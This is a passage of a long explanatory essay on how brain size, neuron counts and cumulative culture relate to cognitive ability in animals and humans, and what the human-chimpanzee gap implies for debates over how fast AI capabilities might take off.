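Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, looked for the distinction by reanalysing published data from five tasks that another team had given to seven primate species, all described as tests of inhibition. Scores on A-not-B clustered with scores on waiting for a larger reward, while scores on three tasks that involved reaching around barriers or ignoring a cup formed a separate cluster. The cylinder task resembles the barrier tasks, so MacLean's combined score may average two different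 abilities. However, seven species are very few for sorting five tasks into groups, and Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for common ancestry, arguing that earlier work had found no effect of ancestry on these results.

### Which measure of the brain predicts best?

The encephalization quotient (EQ) was a poor predictor of performance in all the primate studies above. In the memory experiment, its estimated effect was small and not clearly different from zero, even among the 11 species where brain mass fitted the results almost perfectly. *Why big brains?* mentions that this may be because EQ changes whenever body size does. A lineage that evolves larger bodies gets a lower EQ even if it loses no neurons. There is evidence that brain size has lagged behind body size in this way in carnivores, but not in primates.

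*A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* uses capuchins and gorillas as a counterexample to EQ, because EQ ranks them in a different order than cognitive ability does. But capuchins outscore gorillas on Big G, so the example depends on how researchers measure ability. Findings also conflict on the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* names this ratio and absolute brain size as the two best predictors of primate cognition, but Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found no reliable effect of the ratio.

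Absolute brain size has its own weakness as a measure, because it closely tracks body size. *Whatever you want* reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in primate brain size. Larger animals have more muscle to control and more skin to monitor, and they tend to live longer. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) tested how closely brain size is related to running the body (measured by body size), processing the senses, planning movement, and cognition. Brain size predicted body size most strongly and the other three about equally. Larger primate brains therefore don't seem to be mainly for thinking, and part of any increase in size serves other functions. A calculation that attributes all the extra tissue to cognition will understate the cognitive gain from the part that supports it.

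Neuron count should be a better measure than brain size, since equal masses of brain can contain very different numbers of neurons. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the strongest known correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates is the number of neurons in the pallium, which includes the mammalian cortex. They add that neurons in the pallium's associative regions, which combine information from several senses, may matter most.

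Among primates, however, the claim is almost untestable. van Schaik and colleagues left estimated neuron counts out of their analysis because these correlated with brain size at more than 0.98. Most such estimates come from brain mass in the first place. For primates without a real count, Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, used this formula, with brain mass M in grams:

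cortical neurons = 37.8 million × M^0.891

They then took logarithms of both brain size and neuron number. Under the formula, the logarithm of neuron number equals 0.891 times the logarithm of brain mass, plus a constant. For those species, the two predictors are therefore the same variable in different units, and neither can predict better than the other.

Bryer and colleagues did have actual counts for 12 species, in a study that covered both mammals and birds. They pooled 49 experiments in which 672 animals from 33 species had to choose the larger of two quantities. They summarized each species' precision as a Weber fraction, w. In their model an animal perceives the number n with a random error whose standard deviation is w·n, so larger numbers are harder to tell apart. The chance of correctly choosing between n₁ and n₂ is then:

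P = Φ(|n₁ − n₂| / (w·√(n₁² + n₂²)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An animal with a w of 0.25 would choose 8 over 4 about 96% of the time. Of the brain measures, cortical neuron density best predicted precision, and general cognitive ability also predicted it well. A small brain can have densely packed neurons but few of them, so the finding gives only indirect support to the idea that more neurons mean more ability. The experiments seem to measure an ability animals use in nature, since wild baboons deciding which way to travel have shown a similar precision to baboons in laboratories.

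For birds, *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey by Sol and colleagues, who found that species with more pallial neurons innovate more. So do species with larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size.

Even actual neuron counts don't remove the problem of body size. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the number of forebrain neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex* and proposed that it shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reply that neuron numbers rise with body mass in both birds and mammals, so a very large animal could have had many neurons without being unusually clever. They also consider the dinosaur estimates unreliable. The objection about body size also applies to any comparison between a large living species and a small one.

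Carnivores could provide a better test. A brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons, about 250 million, according to Science News Explores. A raccoon's brain is the size of a cat's but has about as many neurons as a dog's. If neuron number matters more than mass, bears should do about as well as cats on suitable tests, and raccoons should do better than both.

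### Crows, elephants, whales and bees

Crows and parrots are the best evidence that neuron count predicts cognitive performance better than brain weight does. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, around a thirtieth as much as a chimpanzee's. But Olkowicz and colleagues counted 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, about a fifth of the number in a chimpanzee's cortex. Neuron count therefore explains most, but not all, of how a raven can rival a chimpanzee on cognitive tests. The rest could be because each raven neuron contributes more, or because the tests are too easy to show a chimpanzee's advantage.

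Elephants did badly on MacLean's tasks, despite having brains about three times the size of a human's. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* (Nautilus), Herculano-Houzel favors the explanation that they have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Before counting, she and her colleagues had predicted that elephants might have as few as 3 billion cortical neurons, but they found nearly twice as many, close to the estimate for a chimpanzee. If cortical neurons were all that mattered, elephants should have done about as well as chimpanzees. Their poor results are evidence against both cortical neuron count and brain mass as explanations of performance, but weak evidence, because they come from one experiment designed for animals with hands.

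Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect the minke whale to fall between monkeys and great apes in cognitive performance, if its neurons are connected in similar ways and a similar share of them are associative. Researchers have almost no comparable tests for whales, and they cannot give a minke whale the cylinder task.

Honeybees have about a million neurons and can discriminate quantities, but poorly. Bryer and colleagues cite an experiment in which bees learned to tell 4 from 8. With rewards alone, they were right 54% of the time, barely above chance. With penalties for errors as well, they reached 64%. By the formula above, 64% corresponds to a w of about 1.25, which makes the bees a fifth as precise as the animal in the earlier example. Yet desert ants and fiddler crabs navigate by keeping track of their steps. A specialized skill like this may need very few neurons, so a test that happens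 to match one will make neuron number look unimportant.

Fish pose a stronger challenge to the link between brain size and cognition. Caspar and colleagues list studies in which small-brained fish showed several abilities comparable to those of large-brained birds and mammals, including primates. The 2026 study of primate brain functions rejects the suggestion that these results show the link is spurious. Its data support that conclusion for primates but don't explain how fish with small brains have these abilities.

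### What shape is the relation?

Most of these studies assume a shape instead of testing for one. van Schaik and colleagues related test scores to the logarithm of brain mass, which implies diminishing returns to each added gram. In 1999 Beran and two colleagues tested 116 animals from 12 primate genera on how well they adapted when the rewarded choice changed. Their formula, which Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reproduce, is a straight line in cranial capacity V, in cubic centimetres:

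score = 0.05·V − 7.2

Another 100 cubic centimetres then adds five points however large the brain already is, so returns are constant.

Brain volume accounts for about 31% of the variance in Big G, and its logarithm for about 20%, as calculated from the test statistics. Taken at face value, a straight line fits better than a logarithmic curve, which counts against diminishing returns. But only great apes in this sample have brains above about 200 cubic centimetres, so a few closely related species largely determine whether the curve bends. One of them is the chimpanzee, whose behaviour scientists have studied in exceptional detail. Like IQ, Big G also has no natural unit, so the shape of the curve could change if researchers took the logarithm of each behaviour count before averaging.

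The steepness is also uncertain. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues fitted straight lines to the same data using three methods that handle measurement error and ancestry differently. The slopes ranged from 0.005 to 0.028 units of Big G per cubic centimetre, a more than fivefold difference.

Percentage scores introduce a further bias because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose scores rise from 60% correct to 68%, 76%, 84% and 92% over four doublings of brain size. Each doubling adds the same eight points, so the curve is logarithmic and returns per gram of brain diminish. But the ratio of right to wrong choices rises from 1.5 to 2.1, 3.2, 5.3 and 11.5. This ratio more than doubles over the last doubling of brain size, so by this measure returns per gram are increasing by the end. If a test is so easy that most large-brained species get nearly everything right, the curve flattens even when ability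 is still rising. A test that is too hard for small-brained species hides differences among them, which can make a gradual rise in ability look like a threshold.

Distinguishing a logarithm from a shallow power law is even harder. If ability grew as brain volume to the power of 0.1, it would rise by 35% over the twentyfold range from a squirrel monkey's 25 cubic centimetres to a gorilla's 490. A logarithmic curve with the same endpoints would differ from the power law in the middle by less than 4% of that rise. The scatter between species is far larger than this difference, as the capuchin and the gorilla show.

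The choice of curve matters much more for brains larger than any in the sample. In an invented example, a species with a 100-cubic-centimetre brain scores 0 and one with a 400-cubic-centimetre brain scores 1. A straight line through these points gives a human-sized brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres a score of 4.2, while a logarithmic curve gives 1.9. No living primate has a brain between the gorilla's size and ours, so a threshold in that range would also go undetected.

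The choice of tasks also affects the answer. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues cite work in which the species-level factor and individual g correlated at 0.918, but only when g was estimated from tests on which scores varied widely. The restriction is reasonable, because a test that everyone passes provides no information. But it favours tasks on which species differ a lot, and such tasks will make the return on brain size look steeper than a random sample of mental abilities would.

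### Why more neurons might help

It isn't obvious why having more neurons should make an animal better at solving new problems. In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Scott Alexander considers a typical IQ question, which gives a person a minute or less to complete a visual pattern. He wonders how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would help.

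The simplest answer is that a bigger brain could store more past patterns to match against the new one. Alexander doubts this, because someone who practises thousands of such puzzles improves only a little and still loses to a genius who has seen far fewer. The primate memory experiment doesn't support this explanation either, since brain size made no difference to how fast animals forgot. However, it tested memory over seconds rather than knowledge gained over a lifetime.

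Alexander's preferred answer is superposition, a term from research on artificial networks. A network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for several concepts, and those concepts interfere with one another. In a simple model where each concept is a random direction in a space with one dimension per neuron, the typical overlap between two concepts is 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons. Going from 100 to 150 billion neurons would reduce interference by 18%. Alexander suggests that this would let a person search through possible solutions more accurately before losing track of the problem. He offers no measurements from brains, and he is guessing that less interference would lead to better reasoning.

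A friend of his gives a more general explanation. A network with more adjustable parts can represent a richer set of functions, and it can learn more easily because many different settings give nearly the right answer. The friend's example is a small artificial network that learned an arithmetic task by combining sines and cosines. That example explains how one network solved its task and doesn't show that a larger brain would find better solutions.

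Returns to cognitive scale might resemble those in function approximation. If you approximate a smooth curve with n straight segments, the error falls roughly as 1/n², so doubling the segments cuts it to a quarter. For a function of d inputs, the error falls as n^(−2/d), so with 20 inputs, doubling the number of pieces removes only about 7% of the error. This is a power law with steeply diminishing returns, similar in form to a neural scaling law. No comparable measurement exists for animals, whose brains differ in much more than size.

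Biologists tend to propose more specific advantages. *The lemur baseline* describes the hypothesis that larger brains allow faster learning and larger memories. Bryer and colleagues mention another hypothesis, that growth pushes neurons further apart and forces the cortex to reorganize into more specialized regions. The attention account of van Schaik and colleagues has come closest to being tested directly, because it fits the advantage that larger-brained primates had at zero delay. However, they proposed it after seeing the results and have not yet tested it separately.

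All of these explanations assume that brain size causes the difference in ability. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* notes that virtually all the evidence is correlational. Experiments that breed guppies for larger brains are a rare exception. *Adding the neuro to cognition* objects more broadly to using brain size as a stand-in for cognition, because much of the brain has other functions.

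*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticizes the view that the cortex is like an onboard computer, separate from the senses and muscles, and varies between species mainly in capacity. If this criticism is right, what extra neurons add depends on the animal's body and senses. Neuron number should then predict ability best among animals with similar bodies and senses, which would help explain why the results are more consistent among primates than between apes, elephants and crows.

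## What the gap between humans and chimpanzees measures

The argument from chimpanzees to a fast AI takeoff has four premises:

1. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
2. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees.
3. The difference in brain size explains much of the difference in achievement.
4. AI systems gain from added size in roughly the way that brains do.

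If all of this is true, a human-level AI system made a few times larger could be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees.

The figure for brain size is the least disputed. Human brains weigh about 3.3 times as much as chimpanzee brains and have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons. Using the smaller ratio makes returns to scale look steeper, because the same achievements then come from a smaller increase in scale.

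It is much less clear that size explains human achievements. Yudkowsky, who thinks the difference is mostly algorithmic, points out that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. If enlarging that brain had been enough to produce a human, he argues, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. But larger brains need more energy and make birth harder, which could have slowed their evolution even if size was all that mattered.

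### How large is the difference in achievement?

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but human brains hardly grew while people went from foraging to spaceflight. Skulls from Morocco that are about 300,000 years old held brains within the modern range of volumes. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so for about 96% of the past 300,000 years, humans with brains of roughly modern size lived by hunting and gathering. Growth in brain size therefore can't explain the step from foraging to spaceflight, although that step may have required a brain of human size.

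Comparing chimpanzees with human foragers gives a better idea of what the brain itself contributes. The gap between them is smaller but still wide. By 50,000 years ago people had crossed open sea to reach Australia, whereas wild chimpanzees live only in tropical Africa.

Some of the gap also comes from language and population size. There are about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit to working out the returns on an investment portfolio. If the whole portfolio gained 20%, then the more its stocks gained, the less its bonds must have gained. Likewise, the more of the human lead we attribute to language and population size, the less we can attribute to individual brains.

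The comparison fails if the causes multiply one another. Suppose a species' output is the product of its population, how well its members share knowledge, and their individual ability. If humans are ten times ahead on each, they produce 1,000 times as much. Reducing any one of these to the chimpanzee level would remove 90% of human output, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them. For a forecaster estimating what greater individual ability would add, the relevant factor is ten, not 1,000.

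### Small children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared individuals directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks.

In the ten tasks about the physical world, participants had to keep track of a reward as an experimenter swapped the cups, choose the larger of two amounts, or tell from the rattle which cup held food. In the six social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, use someone's pointing to find a reward, follow a person's gaze, or work out what a person was trying to do. The tasks on gaze and intentions made up a scale for theory of mind, the understanding of what others see, want and know.

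| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children outperformed the apes only on the social scales. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on every scale. Herrmann and colleagues took the pattern as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others and use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

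The result counts against the view that size alone produces general ability. At two and a half, a child's brain is roughly 80% of its adult size and more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the children were no better overall than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Human adults would solve nearly all of these problems. We can't tell from the study how much of that later improvement comes from the brain maturing and how much from teaching.

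The equal scores for causality also hide large differences. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks but much worse on the other, which gave each participant one chance to fetch a reward with a stick. In that task, 23% of the children succeeded, against 74% of the chimpanzees. Without it, the children's average would be about 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They suggest that this skill evolved first for understanding people and later extended to objects.

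Guessing also makes the physical differences look smaller. When participants had to find the rattling cup, children were right 85% of the time and chimpanzees 61%, but guessing between two cups would be right 50% of the time. If they either knew the answer or guessed, children knew it on 70% of trials and chimpanzees on 22%. Guessing could help on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so the social gap would have looked wider than the physical one even if the underlying differences were the same.

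Later studies raised doubts about what the battery measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five baboons. A long-tailed macaque's brain weighs less than a fifth as much as a chimpanzee's, but the monkeys did about as well as the apes on quantities, social learning and communication. Chimpanzees beat both monkey species on causality only because no monkey used a stick as a tool. The macaques outscored both ape species on theory of mind, although Schmitt and colleagues point out that following a person's gaze may be little more than a reflex.

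These results could mean that a fivefold difference in brain size has little effect on ability, or that the battery can't detect the effect. The second explanation is more likely, because other experiments have found an advantage for larger-brained primates. Schmitt and colleagues note that psychologists developed many of the tasks to study skills specific to humans, so the social tasks may be too hard for both monkeys and apes, and the physical ones too easy.

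Tests of birds support this suspicion. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study in which 37 parrots often scored no better than chance but still matched chimpanzees on the social tasks, though not on the physical ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens matched apes on both kinds of task. If parrots that often score at chance can equal chimpanzees on the social tasks, those tasks are a poor measure of chimpanzees' social intelligence.

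The human lead in social learning, 86% to 10%, is too large to explain this way. One remaining objection is that the apes had to learn from another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of the social tasks found no sign that the demonstrator's species mattered. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, so shyness can't explain their low scores.

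### Knowledge that no individual could invent

Social learning matters because it allows cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge and improve it over generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cumulative culture, rather than individual cleverness, explains why humans dominate the planet. Part of his evidence comes from explorers who struggled to survive in places where local people lived comfortably.

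In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves but apparently missed essential steps, and they grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

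King's brain was presumably no larger than his companions', so his survival depended on access to other people and their knowledge. The case shows that intelligent adults can't always replace inherited knowledge in a few weeks. It doesn't rule out that individual humans are cleverer than apes, since a chimpanzee stranded at Cooper Creek would probably also have died. Famous disasters are also a biased sample, because explorers who managed on their own are less likely to be remembered.

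Henrich's other main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand inhabitants had far simpler tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in recent ones. Henrich argues that most learners fall slightly short of the expert they copy, and only a few surpass them. A large population has enough of these exceptional learners to keep improving its skills, while a small one gradually loses skills.

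Other anthropologists think the Tasmanians may have given up tools that were no longer worth the effort. In 2005 Mark Collard and colleagues compared hunter-gatherer societies and found that the risk of food shortages predicted the complexity of their tools better than population size did. The Tasmanian case is therefore uncertain evidence about how population size affects tools, but neither explanation involves brain size.

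Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can control how people learn from one another. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes experiments in which each participant modifies a paper aeroplane, hand-axe or basket and passes it to the next. Improvements are more likely to build up when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partially connected. If people copy the most successful examples, they can improve a design without understanding why it works.

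Some animals show a simple version of cumulative culture. Pigeons fly more direct routes over successive "generations" when researchers repeatedly replace an experienced bird with a new one. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the effect with simple simulated agents. Gradual improvement therefore doesn't require sophisticated thought, although a shorter flight path is much simpler than a bow and arrow. The participants in the human chains all have human brains and language already, so those experiments can't show how much brain is needed before culture accumulates.

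Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how brains and culture might have evolved together. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual's brain size limited how much useful knowledge it could hold. Larger brains reduced survival, but knowledge improved it and allowed groups to grow. Individuals could learn for themselves or from others, and their brain size and learning habits evolved.

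Most simulated species came to rely mainly on learning for themselves. Under a narrow range of conditions, however, accumulating knowledge made larger brains worthwhile because there was more to store, and larger brains allowed more knowledge to accumulate. Among species that relied on social learning, brain size and group size correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.42 among the others. The figure for real primates is between 0.48 and 0.61. The match is only rough, and Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed from the start that larger brains hold more knowledge. The simulation shows only that such a feedback loop could have caused rapid brain growth.

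### Culture depends on individual ability

Culture and brain size are complementary explanations. In the simulation, brain size limits knowledge, so culture increases the benefit of a larger brain.

Attempts to raise apes among people also suggest that access to culture isn't enough to produce human abilities. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son. Over nine months Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke. Other apes have learned some signs or symbols, though researchers dispute how much of this counts as language. A human child with the same exposure learns far more, so something about the individual brain must matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is size, wiring or a stronger tendency to imitate.

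Culture can also produce a sudden jump in achievement from a gradual change in ability. Transmission fidelity is the share of information that survives when one person learns from another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists early changes that may have raised this fidelity in humans, including shared attention, greater tolerance of others and language. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* explains that when fidelity is low, each generation must reinvent much of what the last one knew, which limits how much culture can accumulate.

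Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, cites a calculation of this kind in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% halves the chance of an error, which doubles the average number of times that people pass the skill on before someone gets it wrong.

A toy model shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of the previous generation's knowledge K, improves what it has learned by a fraction r, and discovers c units from scratch. The next generation's knowledge is then:

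K(next) = f·(1 + r)·K + c

If f·(1 + r) is below 1, losses eventually balance gains and knowledge settles at c/(1 − f·(1 + r)). If it is above 1, knowledge keeps growing. With r at 10%, the threshold is a fidelity of 1/1.1, or about 91%. Starting from nothing and with c set at 1, knowledge after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, would be:

| Fidelity | Multiplier per generation | Knowledge after 500 generations |
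|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.968 | 31 |
| 90% | 0.990 | 99 |
| 92% | 1.012 | about 32,000 |
| 94% | 1.034 | about 540 million |

Fidelity rises by two percentage points in each row. The rise from 88% to 90% roughly triples knowledge, but the rise from 90% to 92% multiplies it by more than 300. Someone who compared only the final results might conclude that the species at 92% had a far superior brain.

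Above the threshold, better copying raises growth from 1.2% per generation at 92% fidelity to 10% at perfect fidelity. Beyond that, only greater inventiveness can raise it. Greater inventiveness can also move a species across the threshold. If individuals improve what they learn by 12% instead of 10%, the threshold falls to about 89%, and a species with 90% fidelity begins to accumulate knowledge. A slightly more able brain could therefore have started the human takeoff, even though most of what followed came from culture.

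Real growth would be slower than in the table. As knowledge builds up, people need longer to learn it, and new discoveries may become harder to make. Either change would push the multiplier back towards 1.

### Are the one-time gains over?

If humans owe most of their success to crossing such a threshold, an AI system that starts at human level can't gain the same benefit again. Yudkowsky argues both sides of the dispute over one-time gains in a series of objections and replies.

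A sceptic about fast takeoff can attribute most of the human lead over chimpanzees to population and language. The reply is that shared knowledge is useless to minds that can't understand it. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. The sceptic can accept this and still argue that no single brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use. On this view, speech and writing allowed thinking to build up across centuries, and there may be no further inventions of that kind.

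But humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold, rather than 99%, in Yudkowsky's terms. They can't copy a complete skill into another person's head or make thousands of Einsteins, but an AI system might be able to do both.

The sceptic answers that accumulating the first 1% of a group's work may matter most. If a civilization's results depend on how much thinking accumulates, a thousand individuals who accumulate 1% of their work could achieve more than a hundred million who accumulate none. However, a thousand who accumulate all their work would still achieve less than a hundred million who accumulate 1%, because 1% of the larger group's work equals the work of a million people.

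Yudkowsky doubts that nearly all the benefit came from being able to share knowledge at all, and he offers the printing press as a counterexample. People could already speak and write when it was invented, so on that view it should have mattered less, but it seems to have brought larger gains than either speech or writing. The example does suggest that better transmission still helps above the threshold, as it does in the toy model. But as with the Moon landing, it isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to the press, because trade, population and scientific institutions also grew in the centuries after printing.

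Another possible threshold is generality, the ability to think about anything. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), every mind at the human level has already reached it, so there are no superintelligences. The idea resembles the principle in computer science that a universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any other computer.

Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument about communication. An immortal person with endless paper could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand the linear algebra that the simulated von Neumann was doing. Some people probably can't learn linear algebra at all. If there is a level at which a mind can quickly grasp any solvable problem, humans haven't reached it. A stronger sceptical argument is that human-level thinking is enough to discover everything useful. Yudkowsky admits that people can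 understand every future technology they have imagined, but this is weak evidence, since they couldn't have imagined technologies they can't understand.

He concludes that humans have probably crossed some thresholds but that others almost certainly remain, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code. He also concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. The history of human evolution therefore can't show either that the large jumps are over or that another one lies a few multiples of brain size away.

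### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018) makes a different objection in *Takeoff speeds*, that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to produce technology. Skill at science or at accumulating culture would have done little to help chimpanzees survive and reproduce, so simple changes might have made them much better at both without natural selection favouring those changes. Once human ancestors lived in conditions where such skills helped them survive and reproduce, the skills could improve very quickly.

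A champion runner who takes up swimming will improve rapidly in her first year because she has never trained for it, but her progress is a poor guide to how fast an experienced swimmer will improve. Christiano thinks AI resembles the experienced swimmer, since developers try to make systems useful at every stage. They should find the easy improvements early, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than human achievement did.

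He adds that evolution doesn't select traits for their future benefits and that it mostly acts on individuals. Intelligence has been extremely good for humanity, but someone who passes knowledge to the next generation gains very little personally. A trait that later let humans take over the planet could therefore have given only a weak advantage when it first appeared.

Ngo breaks Christiano's argument into two claims, both of which must be true for it to work. He gives 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 15%, although Ngo stresses that his numbers are very rough.

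He considers three reasons why chimpanzees might lack advanced cultural skills:

- Such skills aren't very useful to a species with weaker general and social abilities (40%).
- They would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favour them (45%).
- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Christiano's account fits best with a lack of direct selection. Language, for example, needs a speaker and a listener, and listeners need a reason to trust what they hear. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often beginning among relatives, and language could have started the same way. If culture is instead useless below a certain level of ability, a gradual rise in ability can bring a sudden gain, as in the toy model. AI might then improve abruptly even if developers aim at usefulness throughout.

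AI language models learn most of grammar through general-purpose training on text, which is some evidence that language isn't too complex for a capable learner and may require little special machinery. But the models train on far more words than any child hears, and they can do so only because people had already invented language. The absence of other talking species isn't strong evidence that language is hard to evolve, because humans have had it for a very short part of evolutionary history and a second species would have had to develop it in that same time.

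Ngo also doubts that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. He points out that many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers now leave most of the detailed design to automated training, so they may not notice which important ability is missing. An insight that arrives late, when far more computing power is available, could cause a larger jump than it would have earlier.

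A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replies that Christiano's argument only requires developers to have a different goal from evolution, not to be cleverer. Culture brought little immediate reproductive benefit, whereas developers are rewarded as soon as a change makes their system more useful. This is a good answer to the worry that developers will ignore an improvement they know about, but it doesn't address improvements nobody has thought of.

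In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope connects Christiano's objection to cumulative culture. During most of evolution, each brain started learning almost from scratch, and nearly everything it learned was lost when it died. Genes changed only slightly from one generation to the next. Once people began to build on what earlier generations had learned, progress no longer had to wait for genes to change, so a sharp acceleration was inevitable. Developers train AI systems on knowledge that people have already accumulated, without this repeated loss, so the systems get much of the benefit of culture from the beginning.

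Pope's argument applies best to systems that learn mainly from people. If AI systems began to make most discoveries themselves and pass them on to their successors, they could start a new accumulation of knowledge. Its speed would depend on how well the systems could test and build on one another's work and on how large each system was.

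## What a larger brain costs in energy, wiring and time

A larger brain uses more energy, needs disproportionately more wiring and takes longer to develop. These demands may have kept brains small even where extra neurons would have increased ability. Some arise because animals have to find food and raise young, while others affect any large computing system.

### The energy cost of a neuron

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Judaš and colleagues put the energy share at 3–4% for most mammals and about 8% for monkeys and apes. Brain tissue needs about 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*.

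An animal can't save much of this energy by thinking less. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, cites measurements in which looking at something raised energy production in the human visual cortex by only 8–12%. Anaesthesia cuts the brain's energy use by about 45%, but it does so with a loss of consciousness.

Herculano-Houzel compared the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, with the number of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. On average, the brains used about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day for every billion neurons. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons needs about 516 kcal a day, and doubling the neurons would double that.

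That estimate may be too high. It is about 30% of the energy used by an adult who burns 1,700 kcal a day at rest, and the usual figure is 20%. The same paper also reports that the human brain uses about 53 millilitres of oxygen a minute, which works out at roughly 380 kcal a day and is closer to the usual figure. Doubling the neurons would then take an extra 380 to 520 kcal a day, about the energy in 150 to 200 grams of bread.

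An earlier study, *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (Karbowski, 2007), seems to conflict with the finding that energy use per neuron is constant. It found that energy use rises with brain volume to the power of 0.86, so doubling the volume increases energy use by only 82%. Karbowski nevertheless concluded that each neuron uses more energy in a larger brain, because he relied on the single scaling rule for all mammals that cell counts later overturned.

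The measurements themselves are compatible, because one relates energy use to brain volume and the other relates it to the number of neurons. Under the primate scaling rule, a brain with twice as many neurons weighs 2.19 times as much. By Karbowski's exponent, it then uses 1.96 times as much energy (2.19^0.86), so energy use nearly doubles when the number of neurons doubles. Karbowski later accepted that energy use per neuron is constant in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*.

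The figure of 6 kcal is an average, and a neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. The average therefore works only for brains with the usual proportion of neurons in each. Estimating the energy use of an African elephant's cortex and cerebellum separately gives a total of about 310 kcal a day, whereas the average would give about 1,500 kcal for the whole brain. In humans, the 16 billion cortical neurons use about 250 kcal a day, so doubling the cortex alone would take about half as much extra energy as doubling the whole brain.

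Even if the average neuron uses as much energy in a larger brain as in a smaller one, it may not do as much computation. Neurons in larger brains are generally larger but less active. Karbowski calculated that energy use per synapse falls by about 10% each time brain volume doubles, and inferred that a smaller share of synapses is active at any moment. If he is right, doubling the number of neurons less than doubles the amount of signalling. But he inferred this from energy use, not from recordings of neurons.

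Computers also need energy, and doubling the computation on the same hardware roughly doubles the electricity used. The limit on scale comes from how much energy is available, not from this proportional increase. AI developers can buy more electricity or use more efficient chips, whereas an animal has to find the extra food every day.

### How humans pay for a large brain

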